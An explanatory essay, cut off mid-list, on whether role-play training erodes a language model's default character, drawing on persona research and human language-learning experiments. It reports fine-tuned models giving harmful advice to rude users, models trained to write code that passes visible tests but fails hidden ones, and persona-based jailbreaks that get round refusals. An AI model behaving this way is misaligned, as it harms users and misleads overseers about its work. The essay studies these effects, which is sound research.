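# Does Training Language Models to Imitate Other Perspectives Weaken Their Own Character?

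## How a language model comes to have a default character

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the passage is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training, and most people who use one soon notice that it has a consistent manner. It is polite, patient and likely to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. The same system will also write as a pirate or a bullying landlord if asked. Both the usual manner and the ability to imitate others come from training, which has two main stages.

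### Many speakers first, then one

In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until it predicts the next token well across a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the chance of each possible next token given all the tokens before it.

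That formula has no term for a speaker, but a good guess about who is writing makes the next word easier to predict. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in Understanding AI, describes a test in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given 143 words of an article by Timothy B. Lee, published after the model came out. The model named Lee as the author, though it imitated his style poorly when it tried to continue the article. Fiction requires more than a guess about the author. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) show a base model completing a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, for a job reference. David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that text, the network needs some working model of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

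From here on, "persona" means a character that a model speaks as, including its voice, claimed identity, beliefs and values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona in terms of the training data, as whatever persists across one speaker's texts. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, because their values stay the same when their style changes.

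A base model has no default persona. If asked for the capital of France, it may respond by asking for the capital of Germany, because quizzes on the internet list one question after another. Researchers found that they could get an answer by laying the text out as a dialogue between a user and an "assistant" and letting the model write the assistant's part. Post-training, the second stage of training, makes the assistant the model's default character, the persona it shows when nobody has asked it to be anyone else. OpenAI's InstructGPT work set the pattern in 2022. The company first trained a base model on chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank candidate replies and used reinforcement learning to make replies like the highly ranked ones more likely.

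Early on, the default character had little detail. ChatGPT's first system prompt, the text an operator places ahead of a conversation, described "Assistant" as a large language model trained by OpenAI and left most of its personality unspecified. Companies have since shaped their models' personalities deliberately, through what Anthropic calls character training.

The raw material for the assistant's character seems to form during pretraining, before the model is trained to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo-3-7B, a small open model with published snapshots from throughout pretraining, and searched 17 of them for internal patterns corresponding to four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable patterns appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged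 by the end. The early patterns were rough, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final form, yet they still pushed the finished chat model towards the corresponding trait. Post-training mostly weakened the harmful traits, chiefly at the step where the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that characters differ from one another along nearly the same internal dimensions in both. They conclude that post-training moves a model into one region of this space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there.

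### Four ways to call up a persona

The simplest way to have a model take on another character is a role prompt, an instruction to speak as that character. Lu and colleagues wrote such prompts for 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, and had a second model grade the answers. In some answers the model took on the role completely, but in others it still described itself as an AI while offering, say, legal advice in a lawyer's manner. A role prompt therefore does not always displace the default character.

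Without any instruction, a model tends to carry on in a given voice if the conversation already contains several exchanges in that voice, because pretraining taught it to continue patterns. This works even on base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues made a base model act as a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations before each request.

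Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Post-training is largely fine-tuning, and people other than its developers can fine-tune a finished model further. A model fine-tuned on a character's lines may speak in that character's voice without being prompted to.

The last method works on activations, the internal numerical states that a model computes while it reads and writes. To build a direction for "evil", Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted a model once to express the trait and once to suppress it, used a judge model to discard answers that failed to do so, and averaged the activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is a vector, v. While the model writes, they add a scaled copy of it at one layer:

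h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, μ is the typical size of activations at that layer, and c sets the strength as a fraction of μ. Researchers call this steering. The paper illustrates the evil persona with a reply that tells someone who has found a neighbour's wallet to take the cash and return the wallet empty.

Of the four methods, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Role prompts and examples change the input, and steering changes a calculation in progress, so all three stop working once removed. Fine-tuning a model on a villain's lines therefore also alters the network that drafts someone else's tax letter, while prompting it to play the villain does not.

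### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the most developed account of how these pieces fit together, and they say openly that its main ideas are not new. In its formal statement, *the persona selection model* begins with pretraining, which teaches a network a distribution over personas. Post-training then treats each example as evidence about who the assistant is. If the example pairs an input x with a reply y, personas likely to have given that reply gain weight and the others lose it. As Bayes's rule this reads

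p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, persona) · p(persona)

After fine-tuning, the model still has a distribution over characters, so a conversation can keep shifting it. One can predict what the product will do by asking what the assistant character would do. Marks and colleagues do not claim that this explains everything, or that the assistant is one coherent persona in all settings. They also think that the claim that fine-tuning is literally Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

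The best evidence from Marks and colleagues is that fine-tuned models generalise in odd ways. When Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. The two behaviours have little in common except that the same kind of person would show both. Marks and colleagues also point to assistants that write about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and to a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This evidence is weaker, since almost any theory would predict that a network trained on human writing sometimes uses human phrases.

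The evidence from inside the models is better. An internal pattern that is active when Claude Opus 4.5 withholds information is also active when it processes stories about people hiding their thoughts, and injecting the patterns for secrecy or sycophancy into an earlier Claude model produces the corresponding behaviour. Marks and colleagues reasonably caution that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones.

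The account predicts that training on a character's lines makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would say them in reply to the same prompt, so context matters as much as content. When Betley and colleagues trained models to slip insecure code into answers to ordinary requests, the models' answers began to include wishes to harm people. Training on the same code had no such broad effect when the requests asked for insecure code, presumably because the model was then just doing as asked. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with one praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. Applied to role-play, this means that training on lines plainly marked as a performance should teach the model to perform, while training on the same lines in the assistant's own voice should change the assistant.

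A newer experiment, reported in *Story Imprinting* (2026), complicates the simple account. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans, each written in response to a user's request. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser starts slipping harmful advice into friendly answers after being insulted. In ordinary chat, the fine-tuned model gave no harmful advice to polite users. When the user turned rude, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. The trait carried over from the character to the assistant, even though writing a story on request should be evidence only of an assistant that writes stories.

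The assistant did not pick up habits equally from every character. The same researchers trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on a mixture of helpful and dismissive characters, and gave each type its own verbal tic, such as bringing up bees or crows when told not to do something. The assistant showed the helpful character's tic in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's tic became the more common one. So the model had learned both tics, each associated with a type of character, and its default character drew on the type most like itself. The training data was a concentrated set of artificial stories, and the results were less consistent when the researchers mixed in other data. Still, a fictional frame seems to protect the assistant's character less than the school-play comparison implies,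 and training on an adviser with one bad habit may be riskier than training on an obvious brute.

### Who is speaking

Whether a default character can weaken depends partly on what it is, and researchers disagree about that. Shanahan and colleagues gave the influential early answer in May 2023, in a role-play account that concentrates on base models. They compared a chatbot to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part in advance. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, gives up, and has it reveal the object it was asked to think of. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never fixed on one. They argued that the model likewise keeps many possible characters in play, and that the conversation narrows them down. They saw no authentic voice underneath,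 only "role-play all the way down". Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, note that Shanahan later allowed that some chatbots might be best described as having intentions.

Marks and colleagues set out several readings of what, if anything, lies behind the assistant. On the first, an actor with its own aims plays the assistant and could use the role to pursue them. The actor may be another human-like persona or, in a popular image, an alien creature called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. On the second, an author writes the story the assistant appears in, and the story can turn dark without the character intending it, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*. On the third, the network runs the character much as the laws of physics run a person, so only the character could have goals.

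Some evidence shows a model's default character appearing in text it writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide the next task, with heads leading to a dice problem and tails to a plan to poison a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such pairs, the base model was close to even. *ANIMASK* (2026) found a similar pattern in assigned roles. It had six models play characters from 40 books and scripts, and compared 3,846 of their decisions with what each model did without the persona. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the model's default choice was one the persona would also accept. When they differed, the model was more cautious than the persona. An actor whose habits carry over between roles would explain both results,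 but so would a simulation in which training has spread the assistant's traits into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues concede this second possibility for the coin toss.

Philosophers disagree about whether "role-play" is the right word for what a model does with its default character. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to one thread of conversation, with something like beliefs and desires. In an exchange described in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he held that Claude "realizes" the assistant instead of playing it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic answered that the same network can write John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, and it would be strange to say that it realizes Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that a system that believed it was Kennedy would keep encountering Python interpreters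 and users with coding problems, whereas an AI assistant finds the world much as it expects. If that is right, the model's circumstances support its default character in a way that they don't support other roles, though the argument does not yet have experimental support.

Jonathan Birch, by contrast, calls the lasting companion an illusion, since different data centres may handle successive replies. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, respond that a character arises in the exchange between user and model and can survive a change of machine. Berger and Dung doubt that anyone can yet test such views against each other, because playing an agent well looks very much like being one and the theories seldom specify where the two would differ. Whichever view is true, researchers can use a model's behaviour and activations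 to measure how firmly it keeps to its default character.

A language model first learns to imitate all kinds of people, and its developers then select and shape one default character. People, by contrast, have a character of their own, however unfinished, long before they learn to do impressions or speak a foreign language. Training a model to speak as other people could therefore be harmless, because the network was already imitating people before it had a default character. It could also make the model hold that character less firmly, because the character was added later.

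## Ego boundaries, language learning and imitation in people

Adults who move abroad often master the grammar and vocabulary of a new language but keep a foreign accent for life. Alexander Guiora, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, thought the speaker's sense of self was part of the obstacle. In his view, how people sound is part of who they are, so they have to loosen their sense of self a little to sound like someone else, and some people do that more readily than others. The idea that a firm character hinders imitation owes much to his work, and others have since extended it to language models.

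### Language ego

Guiora called the part of the self bound up with speech the "language ego". *Ego boundaries and attainments in FL pronunciation* (Baran-Łucarz, 2012), a study of Polish students of English, explains his reasoning. Learners usually lag further behind in pronunciation than in the rest of a foreign language (FL), which suggested to Guiora that an accent depends on more than study and aptitude. He thought a person's accent showed how far they were psychologically capable of "stepping into a new system of communication". He also thought the language ego had boundaries that were permeable in children and became less so after puberty. In *The Two Faces of Language Ego* (1994), he presented this as a theory of inhibition to explain why most people never acquire a native accent beyond a certain age.

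The effect of age only weakly supports the theory, because adults differ from children in many other ways. For example, they have spent decades practising the sounds of one language, and they often hear less of the new one than a child at a local school does. Guiora also relied mainly on observations of immigrants, who vary in how much they want to blend in. A better test, which Guiora tried using alcohol, is to make adults' boundaries more permeable for an hour or so and check whether their accents improve.

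### The alcohol experiment

Guiora and four colleagues published the experiment in 1972 and called it exploratory. According to Wieling, Blankevoort and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of alcohol on L1 vs. L2 pronunciation*, the participants were 87 American students who were native speakers of English. They listened to Thai words and phrases and repeated them, sitting opposite an experimenter who worked the tape recorder. The students had no experience of Thai, so they could only imitate what they heard.

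Each student first had a drink containing between 0 and 88 millilitres of liquor (about three US fluid ounces), according to *The Impact of Alcohol on L1 versus L2* (Offrede, Jacobi and colleagues, 2020). Students who had drunk a little alcohol pronounced the Thai slightly better than those who had drunk none, but pronunciation became much worse beyond a certain dose. Accounts differ on the best dose. An article in Slate (2014) puts it at 1.5 ounces, which beat an alcohol-free placebo and doses of two and three ounces. Two blog posts for language teachers, *Alcohol, inhibitions and pronunciation* (2010) and *Enhanced courage and L2 pronunciation through acute alcohol consumption!* (2017), give about one ounce. Guiora and his colleagues cautiously concluded that small amounts of alcohol improve the pronunciation of a second language "under certain circumstances".

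*Enhanced courage and L2 pronunciation through acute alcohol consumption!* reports that the dose that improved the students' pronunciation also made them clumsier at a manual task, fitting shaped blocks into holes. This makes it unlikely that the drink only made them more alert or keener to do well, because then they should have improved at both tasks.

It does not rule out a physical explanation, however. Critics of the experiment, including the language-teaching scholar H. Douglas Brown, suggested that alcohol may simply have loosened the muscles used in speech. Looser muscles could make it harder to fit a block into a hole, which takes precise control of a familiar kind of movement, but easier to produce an unfamiliar vowel, which might require the tongue to leave its usual positions. Alcohol also reduces embarrassment, which matters when someone is making unfamiliar sounds in front of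 a stranger. Guiora's explanation required the improvement to come from a more permeable ego, but the alcohol changed several things at once.

### Empathy, a tranquilliser and hypnosis

Guiora linked permeability to empathy because he thought that picking up how another person speaks was similar to picking up what they feel. His group tried to measure permeability with the Micro-Momentary Expression test, in which people watched film of a face and signalled each time its expression changed. The group treated those who noticed more changes as having more permeable boundaries. Higher scores correlated with better pronunciation in some groups of learners but not in others. Even a consistent link would have been hard to interpret, because a person who notices small changes in a face may also notice small differences between sounds, regardless of how permeable their ego boundaries are.

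In a later experiment of the same kind, the researchers replaced alcohol with Valium, a tranquilliser. Slate reports that it had no effect on the pronunciation test, and suggests that Valium does not lower inhibitions in the way that alcohol does. That may be right, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. If alcohol improved pronunciation by calming people or relaxing their muscles, Valium should have helped too, since it does both. On Guiora's theory, it should also have helped by making people less guarded. The null result could also come from a poor choice of dose. One member of the research team later recalled that the presence of a particular experimenter seemed to affect how people did. If so, a face-to-face pronunciation test partly measures the social situation.

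*Alcohol, inhibitions and pronunciation* reports a 1978 study in which John Schumann and colleagues found that deeply hypnotised people did significantly better on a second-language pronunciation test than people under lighter hypnosis. This fits Guiora's theory well, because deeply hypnotised people have given up a good deal of control. But experimenters can't set the depth of hypnosis the way they can set a dose of alcohol. The people who were most deeply hypnotised may have been better mimics to begin with, or more willing to do as the experimenter asked. If so, the result reflects differences between people and is little evidence of how loosening the ego affects any one person.

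These experiments measured performance only at the time of the test. They give no reason to think that a student who pronounced Thai well after drinking alcohol had a better accent or a changed sense of self the next day.

### Thin and thick boundaries

Other researchers treat permeability as a lasting trait and measure it with a questionnaire. Ernest Hartmann, a psychiatrist who studied sleep, noticed that people who suffered from nightmares seemed unusually open and vulnerable, with thoughts and feelings that merged. He described them as having thin boundaries. People with thick boundaries keep their thoughts and feelings separate and seem solid, even armoured. Most people fall somewhere in between.

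The Hartmann Boundary Questionnaire has twelve categories. Eight concern the person, including the separation between sleeping and waking, thinking and feeling, or oneself and others, and a liking for tidy surroundings. The other four concern opinions about the world, including nations and groups. A high total can therefore describe someone who daydreams, is untidy, or readily identifies with other people, and only the last of these is close to what Guiora meant.

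Madeline Ehrman, who studied language students at the US Foreign Service Institute, found that those with thin boundaries had an advantage in learning to communicate, provided they could "impose cognitive structure" on what they took in. Otherwise, new material could overwhelm them. Students with thick boundaries were less anxious and liked drills and clear rules, but they disliked role-play and other exercises that called for a change of identity. Ehrman thought students with thick boundaries could learn to make them thinner.

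She also described a learner who does well with little anxiety and has thin boundaries towards the outside world but average to thick boundaries within. If that is right, a person can be open to others and still have inner order, and could take on a foreign accent easily without being unsure of who they are. Guiora's image of a single ego that is more or less permeable does not easily account for this combination.

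Baran-Łucarz tested the link with pronunciation. She gave the questionnaire to 45 first-year students of English in Wrocław who had attended about thirty 90-minute phonetics classes, and assessed their accents as they read out a passage and two lists of words. Students with thin boundaries did not pronounce English significantly better than students with thick ones. Three of the questionnaire's twelve categories correlated weakly with pronunciation. Students with less organised surroundings, and those who were happier with blurred lines between things, tended to have better accents. The category for boundaries between people was not among the three, though it should matter most if Guiora is right. With twelve categories and only 45 students, the weak correlations may be due to chance.

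These students had learned their accents in a structured course, whereas Guiora had mostly observed people living among native speakers. This difference could explain the result, because thin boundaries may matter more when learners want to join the people they imitate. Baran-Łucarz points out that thin boundaries can even make an accent worse, because a student who identifies easily with others may identify with classmates and hold back to avoid sounding better than they do.

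### Newer experiments with alcohol

In *Dutch courage* (2017), Renner, Kersbergen and colleagues returned to the alcohol question after 45 years, this time with people who spoke the foreign language. They recruited 50 native German speakers who were studying psychology in Maastricht and had recently passed a Dutch exam. In a laboratory made to look like a pub, half drank vodka with bitter lemon and half drank water. For a 70-kilogram man, the dose was equivalent to just under a pint of 5% beer, according to Maastricht University's summary of the study, also titled *Dutch courage*. The students then argued in Dutch for two minutes for or against animal testing. Two native Dutch speakers who did not know who had drunk alcohol rated the recordings.

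The raters gave the drinkers an average of 61.5 out of 100 and the others 56.7, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected the drinkers to speak worse. They had also expected the drinkers to think they spoke better, but the students' ratings of their own Dutch hardly differed between the groups. When the raters graded separate skills, pronunciation differed, at 6.7 out of 10 for the drinkers and 6.3 for the others, but grammar, vocabulary and argumentation did not.

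This was the closest Guiora's result had come to being confirmed, but the evidence is weak. The difference in pronunciation was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and was one of four such comparisons. Among the drinkers, those with more alcohol in their blood did not speak better or worse than those with less. The control group drank plain water, so the vodka drinkers may have spoken more freely because they could taste the alcohol. Renner and colleagues knowingly accepted this limitation because a convincing placebo can affect people much as alcohol does. Guiora's experiment had a placebo group, so expectation is a less likely explanation for its result.

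A larger study soon failed to find the effect. In August 2018, Wieling and colleagues measured the blood alcohol of visitors to Lowlands, a Dutch music festival, and recorded them reading one sentence in Dutch and a short English passage that began "Please call Stella". At the same festival, 108 sober Dutch listeners rated the recordings of the 87 speakers included in the analysis. The more the speakers had drunk, the less clear their Dutch sounded (p = 0.01), but alcohol had no detectable effect on how native their English sounded (p = 0.97).

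Because Dutch listeners may not be the best judges of an English accent, Offrede and colleagues had 115 Americans listen online to recordings of 80 speakers from the festival and rate their English. Again, alcohol had no significant benefit. However, the two papers share most of their recordings, so they amount to one study with two sets of judges. It also has weaknesses that Renner's experiment lacks. The visitors chose how much to drink, and most had drunk little. The 80 speakers' average blood alcohol level was about 0.014%, less than half the 0.032% that Renner's drinkers reached. Reading a set text aloud also gives a speaker less reason to be shy than arguing with a stranger does.

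Alcohol worsened the speakers' Dutch but not their English, and the difference between the languages was significant. A small experiment in 2014 had found something similar: after drinking, 15 Hungarian speakers made more mistakes in tongue-twisters, except in those that used foreign words. Offrede and colleagues suggest that a foreign accent consists partly of habits carried over from the native language, and that alcohol may weaken those habits while also making the tongue less precise. In the foreign language, the two effects would then roughly cancel out. As in Guiora's idea, something of the speaker's own has to weaken before they can produce the foreign sounds, but here it is a habit of movement, which need not involve character.

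Chang, Tang and Nevins, in *Individual differences in vowel compactness persist under intoxication* (2023), measured speech sounds rather than listeners' opinions. They had eight German and eight Korean speakers read dialogues in their own language and in English, once sober and once at a blood alcohol level of 0.12%, almost four times that of Renner's drinkers. This gave them more than 64,000 vowels to measure. A vowel's resonant frequencies vary slightly each time a person says it, so the researchers calculated the area these variations covered for each vowel, with a smaller area meaning more consistent pronunciation.

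They expected alcohol to make people less consistent in their native language and more consistent in English. Instead, the vowels tended to spread out in both. Among the Germans, the average area rose from 0.391 to 0.460 in German and from 0.316 to 0.395 in English. The Koreans' English barely changed (0.404 to 0.414). The evidence that alcohol reduced consistency overall was marginal (p = 0.08), and there was no sign that it helped English in particular. The people who spoke more precisely when sober were usually also the more precise ones when drunk, with a correlation of 0.93 across both languages.

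A speaker can produce the wrong vowel the same way every time, so consistency does not show a good accent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that alcohol might improve rhythm or intonation, which they did not measure. Guiora's theory would not clearly predict an improvement at that dose anyway, because his own participants did badly after drinking too much. The study is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that a drink gives people better access to the foreign sounds they have learned. Taken together, the newer evidence suggests that a small drink may help some learners when they speak freely in front of another person, though the benefit, if real, is modest.

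### Why a drink might help

Renner and colleagues suggested that a drink helps by reducing anxiety, since people who are nervous about speaking a foreign language speak it worse. They did not measure anxiety, but self-esteem rose slightly during the experiment by about the same amount in both groups, so general confidence is an unlikely explanation.

Offrede and colleagues asked the festival speakers how far they agreed with seven statements about anxiety, one of which described panicking when they had to speak English unprepared. The more anxious speakers had lower-rated English accents, but people who had drunk more were not significantly less anxious (p = 0.21). The study therefore supports only the part of the explanation that links anxiety to accent. It did not fairly test whether alcohol reduces anxiety, because the statements were about how someone usually feels when speaking English.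 A person who usually panics would presumably still say so after two beers, even if the beers had helped.

The link between anxiety and accent is hard to interpret too. At the festival, the anxious speakers also rated their own English as worse, so they may have been nervous because they knew they spoke it badly. Thomas Scovel, one of Guiora's co-authors in 1972, reviewed research on anxiety in language learning in 1978. According to Mathews, he concluded that nobody had established a clear relationship between classroom anxiety and achievement.

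Muscle relaxation is a weaker explanation. It could explain why Guiora's students improved at Thai while they fumbled with the blocks. It doesn't easily explain the Valium result or the spread-out vowels that Chang and colleagues recorded, although their speakers had drunk much more.

The anxiety and permeability explanations are much harder to tell apart. On the anxiety account, the learner's sense of self stays the same, but they care less about sounding silly. On Guiora's account, the self becomes more permeable and absorbs the other way of speaking. Both predict that a drink will improve the accent and that a larger dose will ruin it once it impairs control of the tongue. To separate them, researchers would need to check whether the drinkers also felt more like the people they were imitating, or described themselves differently, which none of the newer experiments did. The anxiety account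 explains the results at least as well, without the idea of an ego boundary. If it is correct, people could become better mimics just by losing their fear of embarrassment, with no loss of character.

### Whether imitation changes the imitator

Guiora's theory is about what helps people imitate, which is a separate question from whether imitating others changes them. A poor mimic might pick up habits from every role while a natural one stays unchanged.

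Guiora and William Acton wrote in 1979 that a learner feels like "a different person" when speaking a second language, and many learners describe taking on another, more confident identity. Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues tested for such a change in *Do bilinguals have two personalities?* (2006) by giving Spanish-English bilinguals a personality questionnaire in both languages. They scored as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English, which matched the differences between English speakers in the United States and Spanish speakers in Mexico.

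The same person answers differently in English and Spanish, so the study is evidence that people switch with the language they are using, not of a lasting change in personality. The different answers may not reflect a change in personality at all. Someone asked in Spanish whether they are talkative may compare themselves with their Spanish-speaking relatives. If asked in English, they may compare themselves with their colleagues instead. Their answers would then differ even though they behaved the same way in both languages.

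Meghan Meyer, Zidong Zhao and Diana Tamir came closer to testing whether imitation affects people after they stop. In *Simulating other people changes the self* (2019), they had people describe themselves, imagine another person's point of view, and then describe themselves again. The second self-description was more like the person they had just simulated. Because the change appeared when people were speaking as themselves again, this is the best human evidence that taking another's perspective can affect people afterward. But the study measured only self-description over a short span, so it does not show that people went on to act differently, or that the effect builds up in someone who does this every day for years.

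Actors do that for a living, and researchers have mostly studied what happens during the performance. For *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet* (2019), Steven Brown, Peter Cockett and Ye Yuan scanned the brains of trained actors. The actors answered questions such as whether they would go to a party uninvited, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as Romeo or Juliet. When they answered in character, activity fell in areas at the front of the brain that are usually active when people think about themselves. The researchers suggested that this might reflect a "loss of self". Activity in some of these areas also fell when the actors answered as themselves but with a British accent, which loosely fits Guiora's claim that an accent involves the self.

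Reduced activity in a brain area is only an indirect sign of something so complicated, though, and an actor concentrating on a part may have less attention for self-reflection. The scans also recorded the actors only while they were performing. To find out whether years of playing other people weaken someone's character, researchers would have to follow actors over their careers and compare them with similar people who never acted, since people who choose acting may have had thin boundaries from the start.

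## The argument from language learners to language models

The research on learners and actors suggests an argument about language models, which runs in four steps:

1. In people, permeable boundaries make it easier to take on another voice.
2. A language model that imitates well has something like this permeability, or acquires it through training.
3. Permeability gained for the sake of roles also affects the default character.
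4. Heavy training on role-play therefore weakens the default character.

### Boundaries in people and in models

The claim about people already looks doubtful, since Baran-Łucarz found no clear link between boundaries and accent. She cites a 2011 study by Waniek-Klimczak that also found none, though it used a questionnaire of unknown reliability. A defender of Guiora could answer that permeability matters mostly when people are talking to the person they imitate. *How personality shapes speech adaptation* (2025), an author's note on a study in the journal *Language and Speech*, describes a test of whether speakers with thinner boundaries adapt their pronunciation more to a conversation partner's. The results suggested that personality affects which features of speech people adapt to. That gives boundaries some part in imitation, but it is a weaker claim than Guiora's.

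Even if Guiora was right about people, a model may have nothing that corresponds to a boundary. Brown and colleagues, who scanned actors' brains, suggest that acting takes something away from the actor because a person has only one voice, face and body, and whatever the character uses is unavailable to the self. A model doesn't have this limit while it is running, since the same weights can draft a tax letter in one conversation and play Dracula in another.

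Roles also seem to add to the default character more than they replace it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT when it answered as the assistant, played four assigned personas and wrote stories, using sparse autoencoders to break its activations into simpler features. The played personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, and added a state of immersion and some content of their own. In *ANIMASK*, the default character also altered the roles. When models continued stories from books and scripts, they stayed in character, but their continuations differed from the originals in a shared way, with flatter, cooler stories that left tensions unresolved.

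Models may still be permeable in a looser sense, meaning that they move easily away from their default character. Lu and colleagues identified a direction in a model's activations, the Assistant Axis, that separates the default character from the average of many played roles. Moving a model along this axis changed how fully it took on roles and how well persona-based jailbreaks, which assign a role to get around a model's refusals, worked on it. A single internal quantity can therefore affect both imitation and resistance, which is roughly the link the argument depends on. But Lu and colleagues changed that quantity directly, so the experiment does not show that practising roles changes it.

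The second step also combines two claims. If good imitators already have permeability, perhaps from pretraining, then the models that play roles best should have the weakest default characters, whether or not anyone trained them on role-play. If they acquire it through role-play training, a model's default character should weaken as that training goes on. Comparing different models is a poor test of either claim, because a more capable model may be better both at playing a villain and at keeping its own character. Comparing one model before and after training is much more informative.

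### Cause and effect

The most serious problem with the analogy is that it reverses cause and effect. In Guiora's theory, permeability causes learning, whereas in the argument about models, role-play training causes permeability. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second, just as the fact that long fingers help pianists play wide chords doesn't show that playing wide chords lengthens fingers.

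Learning may change people's boundaries. Baran-Łucarz suggested that some of her students with thick boundaries had learned to make them thinner during the phonetics course, which would explain why they kept up with the rest. However, she measured boundaries only at the end of the course, so she could not check whether they had changed.

Better evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues, whose participants described themselves as more like a person they had just imagined being. Memories changed in the same way. In one study, 185 people rated how they had felt during 42 events from their lives, then imagined how a friend or the average American would feel during some of them. When they rated their own feelings again, their answers had moved toward what they had imagined, and the effect was still there 24 hours later. In *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (2022),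 changes to memories lasted at least 48 hours.

An even closer parallel comes from phonetics. *Rapid and multifaceted effects of second-language learning on first-language speech production* (2012) examined native English speakers in elementary Korean classes. After even brief experience of Korean, their English had taken on some Korean phonetic properties. Chang adds in *Phonetic Drift* that some of these changes persisted over a year abroad, after the lessons had ended and without frequent use of Korean.

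The argument should start from this finding about humans, because the students were speaking their own language and nobody had asked them to sound Korean. The first step, about ego boundaries, then becomes unnecessary, since drift requires only a connection between the sounds of the two languages. However, drift in an accent is weak evidence about character.

### From the role to the default character

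The third step of the argument is that what a model learns for a role also affects its default character. A network could instead learn a rule such as "when the prompt asks for a villain, write like this" and leave everything else alone, but OpenAI's experience with goblins shows that this doesn't always happen.

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt describing a playful and enthusiastic AI mentor. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company rewarded a model for answers in this style, and the reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in place, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The habit remained concentrated in the persona, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins,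 or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Recycled training data is another possible explanation besides permeability. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's own answers become training examples, and it also found many mentions of goblins in the data it used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. A habit could reach the default character this way even if the first round of training had kept it within the role.

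Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer an account of when habits spread. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Each model trained under one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models in all. The researchers then tested each model under the other prompts and calculated how narrowly the behaviour had stuck to its own:

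Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over the other prompts s′

Here B(s′; s) is how strongly a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour when tested under prompt s′. A large Δ means the behaviour appears mainly under the prompt used in training. If the behaviour is strong under every prompt, Δ is close to zero.

Before the training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state with no system message. The greater this distance, the more the trained behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They also reduced the distance for a "Playful Mentor" prompt by training the model to give the same answers under it as its default character. When they then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, Δ fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, meaning that the cheating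 was just as common under the other prompts.

If these results carry over to larger models and longer role-play, the third step holds for some roles much more than others. A kind mentor with one bad habit could affect the default character more than an obvious villain, which fits the earlier finding that models picked up more from helpful characters in stories than from dismissive ones. The same may be true of people. *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor et al., 2024) found that imagining another person changed people's view of themselves more when that person was similar to them.

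Training on roles could change the default character without weakening it, so the fourth step does not follow automatically. A model that mentions goblins while helping with a spreadsheet has acquired a quirk, but it may hold to its character as firmly as before. The best reply is that some changes clearly would count as weakening, such as becoming easier to talk out of a refusal. Researchers need a more precise definition of erosion to judge which kind of change a model has undergone.

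### What erosion could mean

People who say that role-play erodes a model's character could mean any of five things:

- Wider range: the model can play more characters, or play them more convincingly, than it could before.
- Deeper identification: while playing a character, the model takes on more than the voice. It also claims the character's identity, asserts its beliefs or acts on its values.
- Leakage: traits of a character appear when nobody has asked the model to play it, for example in a new conversation.
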